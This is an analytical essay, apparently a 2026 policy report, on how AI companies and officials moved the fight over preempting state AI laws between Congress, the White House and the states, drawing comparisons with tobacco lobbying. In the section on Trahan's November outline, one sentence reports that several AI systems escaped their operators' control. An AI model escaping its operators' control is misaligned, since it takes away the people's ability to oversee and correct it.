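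Colorado dropped its duty of care and impact assessments when it replaced its law, but providers of high-risk systems in the EU will still have to manage risks, keep technical records and design their systems for human oversight. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, called the EU's changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

Differences in procedure may explain part of this. Colorado's legislature introduced and passed its replacement within two weeks. In the EU, only the Commission can propose a law, and the omnibus took eight months even with a deadline approaching. No single EU official can veto a law, as a governor can. Companies can rarely ask the EU's courts to strike down a regulation before an authority has applied it to them, so xAI would have struggled to bring a suit like the one it filed against Colorado.

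But the postponement gives companies another year to ask for further concessions, some of which won't need a new law. The omnibus lets the Commission limit the Act's duties for products such as medical devices and toys where other EU rules already give equal protection. The Parliament and the Council can block such a decision, but it doesn't need their approval.

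## Venue shopping and the attempt to override state AI laws

The European Commission did not propose exempting machinery from the AI Act, but German manufacturers obtained most of an exemption through the Parliament and the Council. Political scientists call this venue shopping, or taking a dispute to the body that seems most likely to rule in one's favor. American AI companies have done something similar since 2025 by asking the federal government to override state AI laws. People who think the industry has less influence in the states often cite this as evidence, since companies that got their way there would seem to have no reason to seek federal help.

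### How groups choose where to fight

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight whose outcome depends on whether the bystanders join in. The losing side therefore has a reason to draw more people in, while the winning side wants to keep the fight private. Moving a dispute from a state legislature to Congress is one way to change who takes part.

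Frank Baumgartner, who later led the study of 98 federal issues, and Bryan Jones developed the idea of venue shopping in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that how the public sees an issue affects which body decides it, and vice versa. In the 1950s most Americans saw nuclear power as progress, and a few friendly officials and members of Congress controlled it. As worry grew, opponents took the issue to courts, licensing hearings and state regulators, where they found allies, and those fights worried more people. The same change may be happening with data centres, as decisions about them move from planning offices to the ballot.

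Sarah Pralle questioned in 2003 how calculated venue shopping is. She studied Canadian forest campaigners who had made little progress with their own governments and turned to foreign companies that bought Canadian timber. She found that such groups choose venues partly by experimenting and prefer those that suit their beliefs and habits. A company's choice of venue therefore shows where it hopes to do well, not necessarily where it would do best.

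Few researchers have compared venues directly. In *Budgets and the timing, intensity, and composition of interest group lobbying*, de Figueiredo notes that most papers on lobbying cover a single body, such as Congress or one state legislature. He collected total lobbying spending for 38 states and detailed records for nine. Business groups accounted for 86% of the spending in those nine. Apart from session length, most features of a state's institutions had no detectable effect on when or how heavily groups lobbied. Business money therefore dominates lobbying in state capitals too, although he did not measure which groups got the policies they wanted.

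### Tobacco

Victor Crawford, a former Maryland state senator, lobbied for the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade association. In 1995, while dying of throat cancer, he told the *Journal of the American Medical Association* how the industry had fought smoking bans. "We could never win at the local level," he said. Health campaigners might live next door to the mayor, and they filled the hearing with their neighbours, while he was an outsider. The companies' first priority was therefore to have a higher level of government take over the issue. They preferred Congress but would settle for the state legislature, where he said the campaigners could not compete with him.

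Crawford regretted his work and may have exaggerated, but the companies' own documents support him. In 1994 Tina Walls, a Philip Morris executive, described state preemption as a way to move the battle to the legislatures, "where we are on stronger ground".

By the late 1990s, about 30 states had barred their cities and counties from passing stricter rules on at least some tobacco matters, such as smoking in restaurants or sales to minors. Legislators often put these restrictions on local governments in bills that also set weak statewide limits, so a vote for such a bill could look like a vote against smoking. A federal law signed in 1970 barred states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds, and Congress returned part of that power only in 2009.

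The companies' advantage in state capitals did not last. At the end of 2004, 19 states still stopped local governments from setting stricter smoke-free rules for government offices, private workplaces or restaurants, and five years later 12 did. No state banned smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars in 2000, but about half did by the end of 2010.

Crawford's account supports only part of the common claim that AI companies have less influence over state and city rules. He found the tobacco industry weakest in city halls but strong in state legislatures, where many people now expect resistance to AI companies. His explanation is convincing because tobacco companies lost in cities, moved the dispute to state legislatures and repeatedly won there. There is no such pattern yet for AI companies.

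### Why wanting Washington to decide proves little

A company can have good reason to ask Congress to override state AI laws even if it wins more often in the states, because one strict law in a large state may force it to change its product everywhere. Suppose it has a 90% chance of defeating a strict AI bill in each of ten large states, but only a 40% chance of getting Congress to override state laws. If the ten results are independent, its chance of defeating every bill is about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). If it also lobbies Congress, and a failure there leaves the states as they were, its chance of avoiding every strict law rises to 61% (the 40% from Congress, plus 35% of the remaining 60%).

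Companies also dislike complying with fifty different laws, even if each one is lenient. CCIA, the technology trade group, makes the fullest version of this argument. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption.

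That estimate depends on CCIA's own bold assumptions. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national income, so an extra $561 billion in federal revenue implies more than $3 trillion in additional output over about ten years. Yet the Institute for Family Studies found that most state AI laws enacted in 2025 did not directly regulate AI companies. Fear of future laws could also slow adoption, which a count of existing laws would miss, but that makes the estimate even harder to check.

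The cost argument is also weakest for the laws that Congress has come closest to overriding. California's and New York's frontier safety laws are nearly identical, and Illinois's law follows the same model but adds audits. A frontier developer can meet most of its duties in all three states with one safety plan. State laws on chatbots, hiring tools and insurance differ much more, but the main House bill of 2026 would have left most of them in place. Frontier developers may therefore care less about uniformity than about preventing a fourth state from passing a stricter law.

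A company's preference for federal or state rules can also change when the people in office do. OpenAI asked for federal preemption in March 2025, when Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. A year later, with Congress deadlocked, it was asking states to pass laws. OpenAI's turn back to the states would make little sense if companies were simply weak there.

### The moratorium and the defence bill

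In March 2025, OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state AI laws in its proposals for President Trump's AI action plan. It argued that state laws risked "bogging down innovation" and endangering America's lead in AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). State legislatures were then considering more than 781 AI bills.

In May the House passed the Republicans' main budget bill by one vote. One clause would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had.

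Republicans put the moratorium in the budget bill because the bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules allow such a bill to include only measures that affect spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore tied the moratorium to broadband grants, so that a state would risk losing money if it enforced its AI laws.

Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the moratorium, the Financial Times reported that June. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a New York Times essay on 5 June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for federal transparency rules instead of a freeze on state AI laws, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

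The most effective opponents were state officials. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, and 17 Republican governors asked their party's leaders in Congress to drop the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

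The vote made the industry look more isolated than it was. Cruz voted to remove the clause because his deal had collapsed and the result was no longer in doubt. A day earlier, a shorter moratorium with exceptions had looked like it could pass. But the vote made it harder for senators to argue later that a moratorium had broad support.

By August, after five states had passed significant AI laws, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to try again (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules*, 2025). In November Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put it in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Trump publicly supported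 a single federal standard.

This attempt failed sooner. Attorneys general and several prominent Republicans, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected again, and the defence bill needed Democratic votes. Its negotiators left the language out in early December.

In both cases the sponsors attached preemption to a bill that many members felt they had to support for other reasons, which suggests the sponsors doubted preemption could pass by itself. Each attempt went well until people outside the negotiations noticed it, as Schattschneider would have expected.

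### The executive order

On 11 December 2025, days after the attempt to override state AI laws through the defence bill failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force against state AI laws and threatened to withhold from some states the money left in a $42 billion broadband programme after they had paid to build their networks. Cruz had put the same kind of threat in the budget bill, but the Senate removed it.

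David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, had pushed for the order, and large developers and investors wanted the same thing. But Trump and his staff had their own reasons, including rivalry with China and hostility to state rules that they thought forced political views on AI systems. In principle, the order gave companies much of what they had asked Congress for, which is weak evidence that they caused it.

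The privacy group EPIC has opposed each of these moves. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order did not repeal any state laws. To cancel one, the administration would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

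The administration has tried both arguments. The Justice Department made the constitutional one when it joined xAI's suit against Colorado. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, made the other on 1 July 2026, when it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement. Under the statement, federal law would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The argument is that a state makes a company deceive its customers if it requires the company to alter accurate results to prevent discrimination. On this view, an employer would get a misleading list if the state made a company change a hiring tool's accurate ranking so that groups came out evenly.

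EPIC replied on 31 July that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". Another weakness of the theory is that it assumes the original scores are accurate, when Colorado passed its 2024 law mainly because they might not be. A policy statement does not bind courts, and Colorado had already repealed the law in May.

By late November 2026 neither the task force nor the FTC had obtained a ruling that struck down a state AI law. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described states as "increasingly" regulating AI. Brennen counted fewer states passing AI laws than a year earlier, which suggests a more mixed response. Even without such a ruling, the order may have deterred legislators who expected trouble, while those in states that wanted a fight with Trump went ahead.

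On 20 March 2026 the White House also sent Congress a framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed its urgency but warned that an "overly restrictive approach" might lead to legal challenges. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework was only a recommendation, so Congress still had to decide whether to override state laws.

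### The price of preemption rises

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the White House had dealt with AI risk mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws until Mythos changed its position. Around the start of June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

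On 4 June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it would have put federal duties on developers, including safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. In return, it would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

The draft would turn the leading state safety laws into national standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Her staff described the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the bill did not distinguish this from preemption. The draft would also have overridden California's law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and part of another on marking AI-made content. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal standards.

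Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides had returned from Austin, Texas, four days before the release. The ITI Institute, an affiliate of the technology trade group ITI, had paid for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies such as Google, Nvidia and Dell. The aides included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee on AI and staff of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force. ITI was lobbying for preemption, limits on developers' liability and voluntary safety standards.

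The trip is good evidence of access. It probably came too late to affect the draft much, since 269 pages would take more than four days to write, and the draft included mandatory audits, which ITI did not want. ITI still praised the draft because it included preemption.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had already begun advertising against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's state. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, said the draft turned the existing floor of state laws into a ceiling. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework so far for frontier safety but thought its preemption did more harm than the rest did good.

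On 10 June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law that dealt with catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). It wanted any override to be "surgical" and to leave child safety and consumer protection to the states, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

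### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan revised their draft for seven weeks and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with six sponsors, three from each party. Its preemption clause covers much less than the draft's did. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, states could not impose new duties on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

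In exchange, the bill would restore several protections that companies or governors had kept out of the state laws. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, which neither California nor New York requires. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a federally licensed evaluator with access to their unredacted records at any time. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. Violating that order could cost $10 million a day, compared with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation in California.

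The FRONTIER Act would also cover more start-ups. Its heavier duties begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, while those in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The Act would therefore be stricter on catastrophic risk than the state laws it replaced, at least at first. But states could not respond if the federal rules later proved too weak.

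*What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes nine safety groups and think tanks praising the bill. CCIA is not among them. Bullock, who had opposed the June draft as written, called the new one "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". AVERI, which works on AI auditing, still wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. Trahan's office chose the quotations, but people who had criticised the June draft did change their position.

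The bill then stalled. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. By the end of the month, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only AI measure Congress seemed likely to pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs. This broad failure to legislate delayed both rules for developers and the override that many of them wanted.

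On 19 November, sixteen days after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a new outline that changed the federal standard from a ceiling to a floor, so that it would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast wrote that the industry's campaign for one national standard had suffered "a run of setbacks".

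A federal floor would remove most of what the industry wanted from preemption. Illinois could keep any audit rule stricter than the federal one, and Massachusetts could write an even stricter one. Companies would still benefit in one way, because the federal rule would replace weaker state rules.

Courts could also find it hard to decide which law is more protective. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but its law does not cover a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody. If the final federal law covered such thefts but allowed ten days, New York's law would have a stricter deadline but be weaker on what companies must report. Whether New York kept its deadline would depend on whether a judge compared the laws clause by clause or as a whole.

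The election is the most likely reason Trahan changed her position, since she no longer needed to offer Republicans as much to get a bill through the House. But Carson's group and others had been pressing her since June, and public worry about AI had grown over the summer, when several AI systems escaped their operators' control. Companies had already been losing ground on preemption since the moratorium, and the November outline took away most of what they had left.

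### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its preemption mostly matched the FRONTIER Act's. It would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and left child safety and civil rights to the states. But as Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

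The federal rules that Anthropic's bill offered in return were weaker. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department without needing a licence, and the department could not set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The model would normally stay in use until a judge ruled, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary halt a model first and defend the decision afterwards.

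This was venue shopping within the federal government. Hashim attributed the court requirement to Anthropic's experience as a target of a "capricious" administration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, noted that the government had already taken one Anthropic model, Fable 5, out of use without a formal procedure. A company in that position would reasonably prefer a judge to a cabinet secretary. The court requirement could also protect a developer whose model was dangerous, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had put its business interests first.

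Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had called the FRONTIER Act "a step in the right direction", said Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered within three days. He wrote that the company had turned its June proposals into legal language because lawmakers wanted to see them as a bill, and that it had shared the text with a few offices. He admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough". He said Anthropic would rewrite it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

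Cimino also gave a practical reason for including preemption. Some members of Congress, he wrote, have deep reservations about any AI bill that doesn't limit regulation at the state or federal level. If he is right, preemption is partly a concession to win Republican votes, and a company could ask for it while wanting stricter rules overall. That explains why the draft overrode state laws, but not why its federal standard was weaker than one that three House Republicans had already sponsored.

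The draft fits badly with Anthropic's June position that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. It is also rare direct evidence of what a company asks for in private. Anthropic offered the rewrite only after outsiders had read the text, which shows the limits of private lobbying.

### What each attempt would have overridden

| Date | Attempt | State rules affected | What it offered in return | Result by early December 2026 |
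|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Most AI rules, for ten years | No federal rules | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| November–December 2025 | Clause for the defence bill | AI laws generally | No settled federal rules | Negotiators left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | None directly; lawsuits and a threat to broadband money | No federal rules | In force, but no state AI law struck down |
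| March 2026 | White House framework | For Congress to decide | A "minimally burdensome" standard | Recommendation only |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety plans and audits | Sponsors replaced it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Licensed evaluators and emergency orders | Stuck in committee |
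| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft | Similar to the FRONTIER Act, plus state orders to halt models | Registered evaluators and court orders | Anthropic promised a rewrite |
| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | A federal minimum that states may exceed | Full text not released |

Between the summer of 2025 and November 2026, the main proposals in Congress came to affect fewer state laws and put more duties on developers. Anthropic's draft was the exception on duties, and critics attacked it for that. The industry first asked for preemption without offering anything in return. By the end, its opponents would accept only a version that gave companies little protection from states with strict laws.

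### OpenAI and Anthropic in the states

Two of the leading developers used the states in opposite ways during 2026. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) described OpenAI's campaign for similar laws in a "critical mass" of states as a backup, because the push for an industry-friendly federal law was failing. This "reverse federalism" was behind its support for Illinois's law. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, presented the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a common baseline on which Washington could build a national standard.

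OpenAI also pressed Governor Hochul to match New York's bill, the RAISE Act, to California's, according to Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site. This is further evidence that national developers wanted the bill rewritten more than New York's own technology lobby did, but it doesn't show that Hochul acted because OpenAI asked.

Anthropic instead supported a stronger law in each successive state. In Massachusetts, it backed a requirement that leading developers hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk, which the state attorney general would enforce. OpenAI objected and asked legislators to consider something closer to Illinois's law, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic's draft in Congress conflicted with its work in Massachusetts, because the draft would have overridden state rules on the same kind of evaluation.

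OpenAI's strategy makes sense only if a company can get acceptable laws from states, and OpenAI had reason to think it could. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. OpenAI's turn to the states therefore looks more like a move to where laws were passing than a retreat to hostile ground.

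The two companies do not represent the whole industry. CCIA and ITI kept asking for a national override, and CCIA also fought individual state bills, including Connecticut's. A trade group whose members sell many kinds of service in every state has more to gain from a single rule than a developer that already complies with California's rule.

### Congress and the White House as venues

Congress was a poor venue for an industry that wanted to change the law. Any override of state AI laws needed a majority in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate, and opponents had several chances to stop it. The governors and attorneys general who would have lost power could also call their own senators. Many of these officials were Republicans, so party leaders could not dismiss them as opponents of business. In effect, state governments lobbied Congress, with better access than most consumer groups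 have.

The pattern fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that money helps defenders of existing policy more than challengers. Their finding that the president's support mattered more than resources fits less well, because Trump publicly backed a national standard from November 2025 and Congress still did not pass one. He could not get it through a divided party, and by the time a narrower bill existed, his own officials had become more worried about AI.

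The White House was easier to persuade than Congress, because a few officials could decide and some already agreed with the industry, but it had less power over state law. The executive order needed only the president's signature, whereas the moratorium also had to pass the House and Senate. Only the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their laws. The White House was also an unreliable ally. It set out in December 2025 to free developers from state rules, but by the following summer it was reviewing their models and had shown Anthropic that it could stop a model.

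Congress's inaction suited companies that most wanted to avoid federal duties, but not those that most wanted to escape state ones. The deadlock that protected state AI laws also spared developers the FRONTIER Act's audits and emergency orders. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) noted that Congress has a history of getting stuck on technology policy, including privacy and social media.

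The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Democrats will control the House and have little reason to accept a federal standard that bars stricter state laws, and Trump can veto one that allows them. Unless one side gives way, the states will keep their AI laws except where the administration persuades courts to strike them down.
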